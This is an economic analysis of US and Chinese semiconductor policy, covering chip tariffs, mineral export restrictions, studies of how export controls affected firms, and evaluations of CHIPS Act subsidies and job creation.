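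The losses spread beyond Wolfspeed. The Japanese chipmaker Renesas had paid it a $2 billion deposit to secure wafers, and expected to lose about $1.7 billion. Wolfspeed's shareholders kept only a few percent of the restructured company. The US government never paid the $750 million in CHIPS Act grants it had offered Wolfspeed, but it did pay almost $700 million in tax credits after the company came out of bankruptcy. Many of the chipmakers that buy silicon-carbide wafers are in Europe and Asia, so the US share of the losses from cheap wafers was larger than its share of the gains.

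### Who pays the American chip tariffs

In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) concluded a year-long investigation of Chinese mature chips, finding that China's policies were unreasonable and burdened US commerce. But USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) set the resulting tariff at zero until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a rate that the office has yet to announce. The table shows the three chip-specific tariffs in place in late 2026.

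| Products | Rate |
|---|---|
| Chinese semiconductors | 50% |
| Certain AI accelerators from any country, unless exempt | 25% |
| Chinese semiconductors and some materials, an additional tariff | 0% until June 2027 |

The new tariff will cover 18 product categories and be added to the 50% tariff, as Thompson Hine explains in *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026).

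American importers probably pay most of the 50% tariff on the chips they still buy from China. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that US buyers paid almost the full cost of the 2018 tariffs. Some Chinese chipmakers may have cut their prices since, particularly those with spare capacity.

The tariff doesn't cover Chinese chips that arrive inside other products. The Biden administration said in 2024 that about two-thirds of the chip-using American products it had surveyed contained mature chips from China. A factory in Ohio that imports a $2 Chinese controller for a washing machine pays a $1 tariff, while a factory abroad that builds the same machine pays no tariff on the chip. This gives manufacturers a small reason to assemble products outside the United States. In July 2026, Washington imposed general duties of 10% to 12.5% on goods from 60 economies (Hsiao, 2026, *Japan,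 Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*), which may more than offset that incentive.

The 25% tariff on AI chips covers products such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Manufacturing Dive. The White House proclamation that created it, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs and most other domestic uses. It also bars refunds on chips that importers re-export, which lets the government collect the tariff on H200s bound for China.

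Because of an exemption, American data centres pay almost none of the 25% tariff. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that about $143 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with almost no tariff paid. A 25% tariff on all of them would have cost $36 billion. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its latest quarter would have produced about $600 million in tariffs, if customs officers used the sale price. Nvidia and its Chinese customers shared that cost, and the tariff revenue presumably ended when Nvidia stopped shipping.

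The exemption may not last. Stan (2026) reports in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the Commerce Department's update on the data-centre chip market, due on 1 July 2026, was still unpublished in late August. Stan also cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, that ending the exemption would cost $90 billion a year. Much of what data centres paid would be a transfer to the Treasury.

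American cloud companies would probably pay most of the 25% tariff, because Nvidia could sell scarce chips to buyers elsewhere at the full price. The tariff on a $40,000 accelerator would be $10,000, while making its processor dies in Arizona instead of Taiwan adds less than $500 even on the highest estimate. The tariff couldn't quickly create the packaging and memory capacity that America lacks.

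US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in September 2026 that a broader chip tariff would spare companies that produce in the United States (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). The exemption would act as a subsidy for building there. Samsung, for example, could recover some of the cost of its Texas factories by avoiding tariffs on its imports, and this benefit wouldn't appear as government spending.

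### What mineral restrictions cost

China has restricted several materials that AI hardware depends on. Gallium goes into power-supply chips and the lasers in optical links, but not into the main silicon of a GPU. Two of the other materials are rare earths: dysprosium, which strengthens magnets for motors, and yttrium, which goes into coatings that protect chip-etching machines from their own plasma. The prices below are approximate, per kilogram, and come from 2025 trade reports.

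| Material | Outside China | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, mid-2025 | $725 | $250 |
| Dysprosium oxide, May | $850 | $225 |
| Yttrium oxide, November | $270 | $7 |

Without export restrictions, traders would buy the minerals in China and sell them abroad until the price gap narrowed to roughly the cost of transport and taxes. Foreign buyers pay the higher price, which benefits the few exporters with licences and anyone who already holds stocks abroad. Chinese manufacturers that use the minerals gain from the lower price at home, while Chinese producers without licences lose foreign sales.

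American buyers of gallium metal pay only about $9 million a year more than they would at the Chinese price. The United States uses about 19 tonnes a year, and the price gap is $475 a kilogram.

Akimitsu's cost-share formula implies that a mineral's price would matter little even if the mineral made up 1% of an accelerator's cost. If the accelerator costs $4,000 to make, the mineral costs $40. Tripling the mineral's price to $120 would raise the accelerator's cost by 2%, to $4,080. But without the mineral, the company may lose a $20,000 sale.

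In 2024, the US Geological Survey used a model to estimate that a complete Chinese ban on gallium exports could reduce American GDP by about $3.1 billion, more than 300 times the $9 million above. The actual ban on exports to the United States, from December 2024 to November 2025, was less severe, and American chipmaking continued with help from stocks and from suppliers in other countries. Japan had a similar experience in 2026, when China stopped gallium exports to it for four months before resuming them in June (Nurmamat 2026, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*).

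China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium and other strategic metals to the United States until 27 January 2027, but still forbids sales to military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Short extensions let China keep selling the metals while retaining the threat of a renewed ban. They also discourage investors from building gallium plants outside China, since a lasting agreement could bring the price back down.

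Akimitsu notes that Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material appeared. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, and Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing alumina and zinc operations could supply five times the current world production of gallium if they installed equipment to recover it.

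### Price floors and stockpiles

A price floor protects a new producer from being undercut. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth ingredient in strong magnets. The market price was then about $60. If MP Materials produced 6,000 tonnes a year, the guarantee would cost taxpayers

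($110 − $60) × 6,000,000 = $300 million a year

The payments shrink as the market price rises and stop at $110. The government also bought $400 million of MP's preferred stock and may recover that money.

Stockpiles can be much cheaper. A year's supply of gallium metal for the United States would cost about $14 million at the 2025 price outside China. At 5% interest, holding it would cost about $700,000 a year, plus storage. A stock that prevented a $3.1 billion loss in a complete cutoff would be worth holding even if the chance of a cutoff were only one in a thousand each year. But buying that much quickly would raise the price, and the metal wouldn't replace the gallium in imported wafers and finished chips.

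In February 2026 Washington announced Project Vault, a minerals stockpile with about $12 billion in funding, mostly a loan from the US Export-Import Bank. It also agreed to invest $150 million in a Louisiana alumina refinery that plans to recover up to 50 tonnes of gallium a year, more than twice what American manufacturers use. The refinery project would be hard to justify if it only saved buyers the $9 million a year they overpay for gallium, but it could pay for itself many times over if China cut off the supply completely.

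## Statistical studies of what export controls did to firms

Nvidia's accounts can't show what export controls cost it, because its sales were growing rapidly for other reasons. Economists try to isolate the effect by comparing companies affected by a control with similar companies that weren't. Most of their studies use one of two designs.

An event study looks at share prices in the days around an announcement. The researchers first work out how each company's shares usually move with the market, then subtract that predicted movement from the actual one:

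abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Suppose a toolmaker's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If Washington blacklists one of its customers on a day when the market rises 1% and the toolmaker's shares fall 1%, the abnormal return is −2.2%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several weeks gives the total effect. This total leaves out any effect investors had already anticipated, and it measures the cost they expect from the control, which may be wrong.

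The other design, difference-in-differences, compares changes over a longer period. Suppose the average revenue of affected companies falls from 100 to 95 while that of unaffected companies rises from 100 to 104. The estimated effect is

(95 − 100) − (104 − 100) = −9

This assumes that the affected companies would also have grown by 4 without the export control. The assumption fails if the unaffected companies took over the lost sales. If every company would otherwise have reached 102, the true loss is only 7.

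### American suppliers

The main study of American companies is *Securing Technological Leadership?* by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in 2024 and revised in February 2025. The researchers collected every addition of a Chinese organisation to three US blacklists. The most important is the Entity List, which requires a licence for most exports to the companies on it. They then used a database of business relationships, built from company filings and news reports, to find the listed companies' American suppliers.

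One event study covers 156 suppliers and 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which the US government added a supplier's customer to an export control list. Over the next 20 trading days, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5% more than predicted. The shares showed no significant abnormal fall in the ten days before, so the listings seem to have surprised investors.

The average supplier lost $857 million of market value, and multiplying this by 156 gives the study's total loss of about $130 billion over 12 years of announcements. A 2.5% loss of $857 million implies an average market value of $34 billion, so large companies probably account for most of the total. For a shorter period ending two days after the announcement, the 95% confidence interval for the average loss is 1.5% to 3.8%, which would imply a total of roughly $80 billion to $200 billion.

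The suppliers' finances also worsened. The next table compares 126 affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry over the three years after a listing.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | −25% of its average |
| Cash flow | −20% of its average |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

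Banks also cut term loans to affected suppliers, charged them higher interest rates and lent for shorter periods. The suppliers' credit lines didn't shrink.

The 8.6% fall in revenue is surprisingly large, given that only 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers were Chinese and Washington had listed only some of those. One reason is that suppliers also pulled back from unlisted Chinese customers. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships than similar companies and began 60% to 68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. They may have feared that an unlisted customer would resell to a listed one, which could put the supplier in breach of the controls. Chinese customers may also have placed larger orders than average, which the 9.4% figure would not reflect because the database counts customers, not sales.

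The way the study selected suppliers may exaggerate the damage to their accounts. Washington often listed the same Chinese group several times as it discovered more subsidiaries. Crosignani and colleagues dropped 17 of the 156 suppliers from this comparison because a later listing of their customer hurt their shares more than the first one did. They reason that the first listing covered only a minor part of the customer's business. Selecting suppliers by how far their shares fell makes a large loss more likely to appear, but including all of them gave similar, though less precise, results.

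The suppliers didn't find replacement customers within three years. Their total number of customers fell, the number in America stayed about the same, and the number in Europe and allied Asian countries didn't rise. These counts don't include extra purchases by existing customers, but the fall in revenue suggests that any increase didn't make up for the lost sales.

This result applies poorly to accelerators after 2023, when other buyers wanted nearly everything Nvidia could make. It applies better to the electronics and machinery companies that make up most of the sample, because they had to look for customers in ordinary markets.

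In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, Basker and Kamal (2026) found similar side effects in US export records. After Washington restricted exports to Russia in 2014, affected American companies also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Russia was a much smaller market than China, so the effects of controls on China may differ in size. But the study supports the finding that controls cost exporters more than the sales they forbid. These costs may also be spreading, since the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

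### Why chip companies' research spending still rose

Andreas Schumacher's 2024 CSIS study, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, found no sign that the controls had damaged research. It covers 30 large chip companies from the United States and allied countries. Schumacher used executives' statements to investors to identify which companies each control had affected, then compared those companies' research spending in the two years before and after the control.

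| Control | Affected companies' research spending | Other companies' research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | about +30% | about +30% |
| Chip and tool controls, October 2022 | +68% | +27% |

Patent filings also rose faster at the companies affected by Huawei's listing, by 21% compared with 12%. Schumacher couldn't repeat this test for the 2022 controls because patent offices take 18 months to publish an application.

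The 68% figure doesn't show whether the controls raised or lowered research spending. Schumacher points out that the companies that lost Chinese sales in 2022 were mostly those selling to AI data centres, where demand was booming. If the AI boom alone would have raised their research spending by 80%, the controls lowered its growth by 12 percentage points. If the boom would have raised it by only 50%, the controls added 18 points.

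The sample also overrepresents successful firms. Schumacher used the companies in an index of chip stocks as of September 2024, so a company that had shrunk too much to stay in the index by then wouldn't appear.

The 2019 comparison is fairer because the AI boom hadn't started. It also overlaps with the period of the New York Fed study, and the two results are compatible because a company can earn less and still protect its research budget, particularly if it expects to need new products to replace the lost sales. In that study, Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers cut jobs but not capital spending. The disagreement for 2019 is therefore mostly due to the choice of measure, while the disagreement for 2022 is probably mostly due to the AI boom.

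Other research conflicts with the CSIS result. Anwar and colleagues found that controls reduced innovation at American suppliers of the targeted products, according to *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026). Company size may partly explain the difference. The CSIS sample consists of large, mostly profitable companies that can keep funding research when sales fall, while a smaller supplier might have to cut back.

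### Chinese companies on the Entity List

In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimate that being put on a US export-control list cut a Chinese company's revenue by 58%, its total assets by 36% and its workforce by 33%. They compared listed companies with similar Chinese companies that Washington hadn't listed, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. All three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

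If the revenue and employment figures describe the same companies, revenue per worker fell by about 37% (0.42 / 0.67 = 0.63). Revenue per worker is a crude measure of productivity, but the drop suggests that the companies not only shrank but also had trouble replacing what they used to buy from America.

The sample covers only the 149 of 1,227 listed Chinese companies that had enough data to study. Before listing, these companies had an average of 637 employees and revenue of about 700 million yuan, less than a thousandth of Huawei's. They come from many industries besides chips.

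Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on solvency and concluded that listing doesn't usually put companies out of business. Their sample is badly suited to testing this because it includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, which would exclude a company that closed after one year.

The estimate of lost revenue could also be too high. A listed company can move contracts to a sister company that isn't on the list, and the connection wouldn't appear in the data. If a group moved half of a listed subsidiary's sales to an unlisted one, the study would record a 50% loss even though the group had lost no revenue.

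Most research finds that innovation increased at companies affected by export controls. The 2007 rule on dual-use goods raised affected Chinese companies' research spending by 49% and also increased their patenting. Albertson and colleagues cite four studies that found increases in listed companies' patent filings, research intensity or other measures of innovation.

These findings can all be true together, but some of the measures are weak. Research intensity, for example, is research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise when revenue falls, even if the company does the same amount of research. A company that has revenue of 100 million yuan and spends 5 million on research has a research intensity of 5%. If its revenue falls by 58% and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity rises to about 12%.

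Patent counts can overstate progress. A company that loses access to an American valve may design and patent its own. This raises the count, but the company may only have gained a replacement, probably a more expensive one, for a part it used to buy. Chinese local governments have also paid companies to file patents, which makes the count a poor guide to what a company can build. None of these measures shows whether SMIC's yields or Huawei's accelerators improved.

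Chinese software developers may have adjusted too. Jin and colleagues tracked "forks", the copies that programmers make of open-source code to change it. Around major US policy announcements, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in China and 0.012 in the United States. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less compute. Both changes would reduce the harm from a chip shortage. However, the release of important Chinese models in the same years could have caused much of the increase in forks.

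### Where China bought its tools

Chinese purchases of chipmaking tools from other countries surged after the United States imposed export controls. Bonnet and colleagues, economists at the European Commission's research centre, examined monthly exports from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled chip-related products to China. These comparisons account for worldwide changes in demand for a product and changes in China's overall demand.

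| Controlled product and exporter | Change in exports to China |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21% |
| Tools from the United States | No significant change |
| Tools from the European Union | +139% |
| Tools from Singapore | +94% |
| Tools from Japan | +65% |
| Tools from Taiwan | −38% |
| Tools from all six non-US exporters | +66% |

The 66% increase is worth about $11.5 billion a year. The estimated increase is only 23% under a second statistical method, which gives small trade flows as much weight as large ones.

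The American chip figure is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −39% to zero. It also omits most of Nvidia's accelerators, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and trade statistics count those shipped from there to China as Taiwanese exports. Taiwan's exports of controlled chips to China fell by about 26%.

Chinese factories probably bought many of the tools early. The increase was 28% after the October 2022 controls and 74% after the next round in late 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan were also tightening their rules. A factory that needs ten machines a year but expects a ban might buy 18 one year and two the next. A study that stopped after the first year would show an 80% increase, even though the factory bought the same 20 machines over two years that it would have bought anyway. The fall in China's share of ASML's sales in 2025 suggests that some of the buying was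 early.

The effects of subsidies are harder to separate from those of the controls. If the Chinese government paid for new chip factories in 2023, those factories needed lithography and etching machines with or without US controls. Comparing controlled tools with uncontrolled ones should remove some of this demand from the estimate. However, the uncontrolled group includes pumps, fans and filters that many other industries buy, so it may not closely track spending on chip factories. The study's estimate of the controls' effect probably includes some purchases that subsidies caused.

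The customs categories also mix tools for advanced chips with tools for mature ones, so China could have bought far more equipment without getting closer to making better accelerators.

### Whether the controls worked like a Chinese subsidy

Export controls can protect Chinese chipmakers from American competition, as a tariff would. If the controls acted as a subsidy, Chinese customers should have moved orders to local suppliers, and those suppliers should have gained more from the orders than they lost through restrictions on their own inputs.

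There is good evidence that Chinese customers switched suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies ended relationships with American suppliers and formed new ones with Chinese suppliers, with no significant change in their total number of suppliers. Companies in third countries that already supplied them also earned more revenue, especially those based in US allies, so some of the lost American business went to Europe and Japan instead of China.

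Research by the economist Jesse Schreger also finds that restricted Chinese companies become more likely to change suppliers and invest in domestic alternatives, according to Columbia Business School's *Which Chokepoint Wins in a Game of Geoeconomic Top Trumps?* (2026). *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Maggiori, 2026) describes a related project that uses language models to extract such responses from analyst reports and earnings calls, including calls by Chinese companies. This method can pick up decisions long before they appear in accounts. But Chinese executives have a political reason to tell investors that they are buying local products, so the calls may overstate how much has changed.

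The size of the protection is harder to estimate. Bonnet and colleagues convert the fall in American chip exports into the export tax that would have had the same effect:

equivalent tax = fall in exports / trade elasticity

The trade elasticity is the percentage by which exports fall when their price rises by 1%. The 21.6% fall is equivalent to a tax of 4.3% if the elasticity is 5, a common estimate for manufactured goods, or 7.2% if it is 3.

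Subsidies to Chinese chip companies reached nearly 10% of their revenue in 2021 and 2022. A 4.3% tax on American chips would help those companies less, particularly because they would still have to compete with Korean and Taiwanese suppliers. For chips in general, the controls probably did less for Chinese producers than the subsidies did. The 4.3% average is a poor guide to the best accelerators, where the protection is much stronger because American companies can't sell them in China at any price.

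The controls also hurt many of the companies they might be expected to protect. The 58% fall in revenue is the opposite of what a subsidy would normally do. The companies most likely to gain are unlisted Chinese suppliers that sell to listed customers and can still import what they need. SMIC could gain orders from Huawei, which can no longer order chips from TSMC, but it can't buy the best tools to make them.

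Bonnet and colleagues also found that Chinese exports of controlled chips fell by about 18% relative to similar products, while China's production capacity grew. They conclude that Chinese buyers absorbed the extra output. This is consistent with a protected home market, but foreign customers may also have avoided Chinese chips for political reasons.

Some of the switch to Chinese suppliers would have happened without the controls. In *Back & Forth 5*, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS debate Macchiavelli, one of the economists behind the New York Fed study, and argue that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency began before the current controls. They are right about the dates, and the controls should be credited only with speeding up the switch. Macchiavelli says there is little or no evidence on how much they sped it up.

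Comparing listed Chinese companies with unlisted ones partly solves this problem, because a national campaign affects both. The comparison fails if Beijing gives extra help to the companies that Washington lists. Russia's government did something similar after 2014, when companies under sanctions received more subsidies, state contracts and loans, according to research that Albertson and colleagues review. They also cite a study finding that US listings made Chinese subsidies more effective by easing companies' access to finance. A rise in a listed company's research spending may therefore come from the control, the subsidy or both.

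The claim is most plausible for accelerators, where the statistical evidence is weakest. The New York Fed's data on business relationships end in September 2023, and the European trade data end in August 2024. The MITRE sample excludes nearly 500 Chinese companies that the United States listed in 2023 and 2024, because they don't yet have three years of accounts from after their listing. None of the studies covers the H20 restrictions of April 2025.

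More recent data may not settle the question either. China has too few accelerator designers for a reliable comparison between affected and unaffected companies. Since mid-2025, Beijing has also discouraged purchases of the same Nvidia chips that Washington restricts, so a study would have to separate the effects of the two governments' policies on Huawei's orders.

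## Evaluations of the subsidy programmes

By January 2025 the US Commerce Department had signed CHIPS Act awards of up to $30.7 billion with 19 companies, for 40 factory projects. Two of the companies also received $5.5 billion in loans. About 59% of the award money was for the most advanced processors, 20% for advanced memory and 10% for current-generation and mature chips, according to the Congressional Research Service. Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements totalling about $1.6 billion, and public records showed no final award for any of them by June 2026.

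Little of this money goes to the production steps that the United States most lacks for making accelerators. Amkor received $407 million for a packaging plant in Arizona, and SK Hynix received $958 million, partly as a loan, for a plant in Indiana that will package HBM. Together, the two companies received less than 4% of the awards and loans. TSMC also plans two advanced packaging plants in Arizona, but most of its award was for making processors.

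The last of the projects is due to finish in October 2033, and many have already slipped.

| Factory | Production first planned for | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first in Arizona | 2024 | Began in late 2024, after a warning of 2025 |
| TSMC, second in Arizona | 2026 | 2028, then moved forward to 2027 |
| Intel, Arizona | 2024 | Began in late 2025 |
| Intel, Ohio | 2025 | 2030 |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | Late 2030 |
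| Amkor, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 |

The companies blamed delays on late award decisions, a shortage of workers who can install chipmaking equipment, and environmental reviews. Demand seems to have mattered at least as much. Intel slowed work in Ohio and said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find customers, while TSMC sped up its second Arizona factory because customers wanted more AI chips.

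In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that an award should be 4% or less of a project's value. TSMC and Micron met that standard by promising to invest more. In 2024, TSMC's $6.6 billion grant was about 10% of its planned investment of $65 billion. Judging by figures in *Where the CHIPS Fall* (Wu and Liu, Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, August 2026), TSMC's commitment has since grown to about $265 billion, so the same grant is now 2.5% of the total. Micron's commitment rose to $200 billion, and its award increased by $275 million. These ratios are weak evidence of a better deal for taxpayers, because a company can announce spending for the late 2030s and later drop it.

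The department is now signing smaller research awards. In September 2026 it committed $775 million to five companies for quantum computing and took ownership stakes in return (Hsiao, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*, 2026). In October it followed with up to $389 million for four companies working on power chips and materials (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026). Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, describes a shift from subsidising foundries to supporting a broader AI computing industry. But quantum computers are unlikely to add to the supply of AI compute for years.

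### Did the CHIPS Act create jobs?

The main national study is *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* by Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025). They couldn't yet get factory-level data, so they compared counties in two ways, using quarterly employment records from 2015 to early 2025. In each comparison, they weighted the unaffected counties so that their chip employment matched the trend in the affected counties before June 2021.

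| | Counties with any chip facility, compared with other high-tech counties | Counties with a chip factory, compared with counties that only have other chip facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Affected counties | 149 | 83 |
| Comparison counties | 752 | 66 |
| Extra chip jobs per affected county | 110 | 180 |
| National total | about 16,400 | about 14,900 |
| 95% range for the total | 6,200 to 26,700 | 6,400 to 23,500 |
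| Extra construction jobs per affected county | 136 | 203 |

Chip employment in the affected counties rose by about 12%. The three economists estimate another 15,000 to 30,000 jobs, including those in construction and at suppliers, although many of the construction jobs will end when the factories are finished. They found no clear effect on total employment or output in those counties. The industry had forecast 42,000 new chip jobs.

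The increase in jobs began in the summer of 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the CHIPS Act, and was mostly over by the time the act became law in August 2022. The first final award came two years later. If the act caused these jobs, companies must have hired in anticipation of it. Some evidence suggests they did. Shares in American chip manufacturers jumped the day after a senator introduced the earlier bill, and the head of the foundry SkyWater told investors that year that he was confident the bill would become law.

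Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, an economist who commented on the study by Erten and colleagues, is less convinced. The comparison counties had almost no chip workers, never more than 3,000 in total, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened to chip employment without the act. In practice, the method measures only how much employment rose in the counties that had chip companies. Chodorow-Reich instead compared chipmaking with other high-tech industries and still found unusually fast growth from May 2021.

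That growth may have come from the worldwide chip shortage. Chodorow-Reich found that German chip employment followed a similar path, after removing jumps caused by changes in how Germany classifies its factories. Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already severe by early 2021, about five months before American hiring took off, and that Canada had no similar increase. But five months seems a plausible time for a company to decide on an expansion and recruit engineers, so their reply only partly answers the objection. The shortage also helped persuade Congress to pass the act, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

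The jobs may not have lasted either. Pinelopi Goldberg, the other commentator, pointed out that national chip employment had lost almost all of its gain by February 2025, when Intel was cutting staff. At the same discussion, John Haltiwanger noted that much of the earlier increase came from fewer plant closures and layoffs, and wondered whether the act was helping weak businesses survive.

### The county with the most investment

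Wu and Liu studied Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. TSMC and Intel have committed about $300 billion there, more than any other American county has attracted for chips. For each industry, they selected 40 counties with similar employment and left out Maricopa's neighbours and other counties with very large chip projects. They weighted the rest to match Maricopa's growth before TSMC broke ground in April 2021. They estimate the effect as the gap that opened afterwards between Maricopa and the weighted counties.

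| Jobs compared with the estimate without the investment | Average, April 2021 to December 2025 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | +9,700 | +14,900 |
| Suppliers and technical services | +7,100 | +11,600 |
| Chip manufacturing | No measurable change | −1,300 |

TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people in Arizona by early 2025, but Intel was shrinking its workforce there. More than 80% of the supplier jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services, because most specialised suppliers still make their products elsewhere. The supplier estimates are less certain than the construction estimates, since only one of the eight supplier industries showed a significant increase under the stricter of two statistical tests.

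The results fit Goldberg's doubts about lasting jobs better than they fit the national estimate, although Maricopa would presumably have lost more chip jobs when Intel cut back if TSMC hadn't been there. Chip factories also need few workers for their cost. American chipmakers spend about $100,000 a year on plant and equipment per employee, compared with $16,000 across all manufacturing.

### Why dollars per job is a poor measure

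Dividing the $30.7 billion of awards by about 15,500 direct jobs gives

$30.7 billion / 15,500 ≈ $2 million per job

The $2 million figure compares money that companies will mostly receive later with jobs that appeared before they received any. Counting only the money paid by August 2022 would give a cost of zero, which is just as misleading. The county comparisons also miss factories in places that had no chip industry before, and most of the subsidised factories had not opened when the data ended. On the other hand, the figure leaves out the tax credit, which will probably cost more than the awards.

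Wu and Liu do a similar calculation for Maricopa. They divide $14.5 billion of grants by the 26,500 extra jobs in 2025, which gives about $550,000 per job, or nearly $1 million counting tax credits. Earlier studies of government stimulus spending found $22,000 to $125,000 per job.

The figure for grants looks too high because it includes Intel's whole award of $7.9 billion, part of which is for factories in Oregon and Ohio. If half of the award is for Arizona, the grants come to about $400,000 per job. But more than half of the 26,500 jobs are in construction, and the total leaves out the 1,300 jobs missing from chip manufacturing.

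Even an accurate cost per job would be a bad way to judge the act. The American labour market in 2022 was the tightest in decades, so many of the people hired would otherwise have worked elsewhere. If an engineer leaves a job paying $100,000 for one paying $115,000, the engineer gains $15,000 a year, not $115,000. Judging the act by jobs would also favour the least automated factories, which would probably make the most expensive chips.

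Goldberg suggests judging the programme by whether the new factories produce chips, how advanced the chips are and what they cost. By those measures it has had some success. TSMC and Intel both make advanced processors in Arizona, and TSMC's added cost is small relative to the price of an accelerator. But four of the six factories the two companies have promised in the state had not started production by the end of 2025.

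### How much American investment would have come anyway

TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020 and broke ground 16 months before the CHIPS Act passed. Intel announced its new Arizona factories in March 2021. Both companies may have been counting on federal money, since officials were already negotiating with chipmakers and Congress was considering bills. GlobalFoundries reportedly waited for the act before submitting construction plans for a second factory in New York, which is better evidence that subsidies affected investment decisions. But every applicant had a reason to tell the government that its project depended on the money.

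The later commitments are harder to attribute to the grants. TSMC roughly quadrupled its planned investment without receiving a larger grant. The higher tax credit, the threat of chip tariffs and the AI boom could each explain part of the increase, and nobody has separated their effects.

The value of the higher tax credit depends on how strongly companies respond to it. Raising the rate from 25% to 35% cuts what a company pays for a $100 factory from $75 to $65. Suppose companies would have invested $100 billion at the old rate, which would have cost the Treasury $25 billion. If investment rises by e% for each 1% fall in cost, the new total is

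investment = $100 billion × (75 / 65)^e

| Response e | New investment | Extra cost to the Treasury | Cost per extra dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | $10 billion | No extra investment |
| 0.5 | $107 billion | $13 billion | $1.70 |
| 1 | $115 billion | $15 billion | $1.00 |
| 2 | $133 billion | $22 billion | $0.65 |

Even if companies respond fairly strongly to a higher subsidy rate, much of the extra money goes to factories they would have built at the old rate. The response is probably weak in the short run, because skilled workers, permits and chipmaking machines limit how fast anyone can build. It could be stronger over a decade, when companies can choose between Arizona, Taiwan and Japan for their next factory.

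The deadline at the end of 2026 makes the credit look more effective than it is. A company planning to start work in March 2027 can save 35% by starting in December 2026, and the factory will appear in the statistics as a response to the credit. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, Michel (2026) calls the credit a subsidy for data centres and argues that Congress should let it expire on schedule. The case for expiry is strongest for memory and advanced processors, where the AI boom already makes new factories very profitable. It is weaker for mature chips, because the awards mostly left them out and several large chipmakers plan to make fewer of them.

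A similar problem arises between states. The Commerce Department required applicants to show that state and local governments were also offering support. If Arizona's incentives persuade a company to build there instead of in Texas, Arizona gains a factory that the country would have had anyway.

### How the OECD reached its 59%

The best-known estimate of what Chinese subsidies achieved is the OECD's finding that they explain 59% of Chinese companies' gains in world market share between 2005 and 2023. It covers Chinese companies in all 15 industries of the MAGIC database, from steel to solar panels. The OECD first estimated how much a company's market share rises when its subsidy intensity (subsidies divided by revenue) exceeds the average for its industry. It then calculated

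share explained = (estimated effect × extra subsidy intensity) / actual change in market share

Suppose each extra percentage point of subsidy intensity raises a company's market share by 0.02 points a year. A company with subsidies worth 7% of its revenue, in an industry where the average is 2%, would be expected to gain 0.1 points a year from its five extra points. If its market share actually grows by 0.17 points, subsidies explain 59% of the gain. The OECD applies this calculation to Chinese companies as a group because results for single companies vary too much to be useful. Across companies from all countries that gained market share, subsidies explain 22% of the gain.

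The 59% figure depends heavily on the estimated effect of subsidies, and would fall to about 30% if that effect were half as large. The OECD's methods give quite different estimates of it. In some, one extra point of subsidy intensity has about the same effect as a typical year's change in market share, while in others about three-quarters of yearly changes are larger than the effect. The estimate would be too high if governments favour companies that are about to grow anyway and the methods don't fully correct for this. Leaving out state equity could make the figure too high or too low.

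The 59% figure shouldn't be applied to chips alone, because Chinese companies made some of their largest gains in solar panels, shipbuilding, steel and aluminium, where buyers care mostly about price. A cheaper accelerator is harder to sell if it runs a customer's software badly.

### Subsidies and productivity

*The market implications of industrial subsidies*, the OECD study that the 59% comes from, found that subsidies brought no clear gain in productivity or profit and either had no effect on investment or reduced it. The investment finding may not hold for Chinese chips, where public money has plainly paid for factories. The data exclude the Big Fund's equity, and an average across 15 industries can hide a different result in one of them.

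Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren examined companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018. Less productive companies tended to receive more subsidies, and subsidies for research or new equipment did not make recipients more productive. Subsidies were associated with higher employment, which may be what some officials wanted. In a separate study of Made in China 2025, Branstetter and Li found that targeted companies received more innovation subsidies but showed little sign of higher productivity, patenting or profit.

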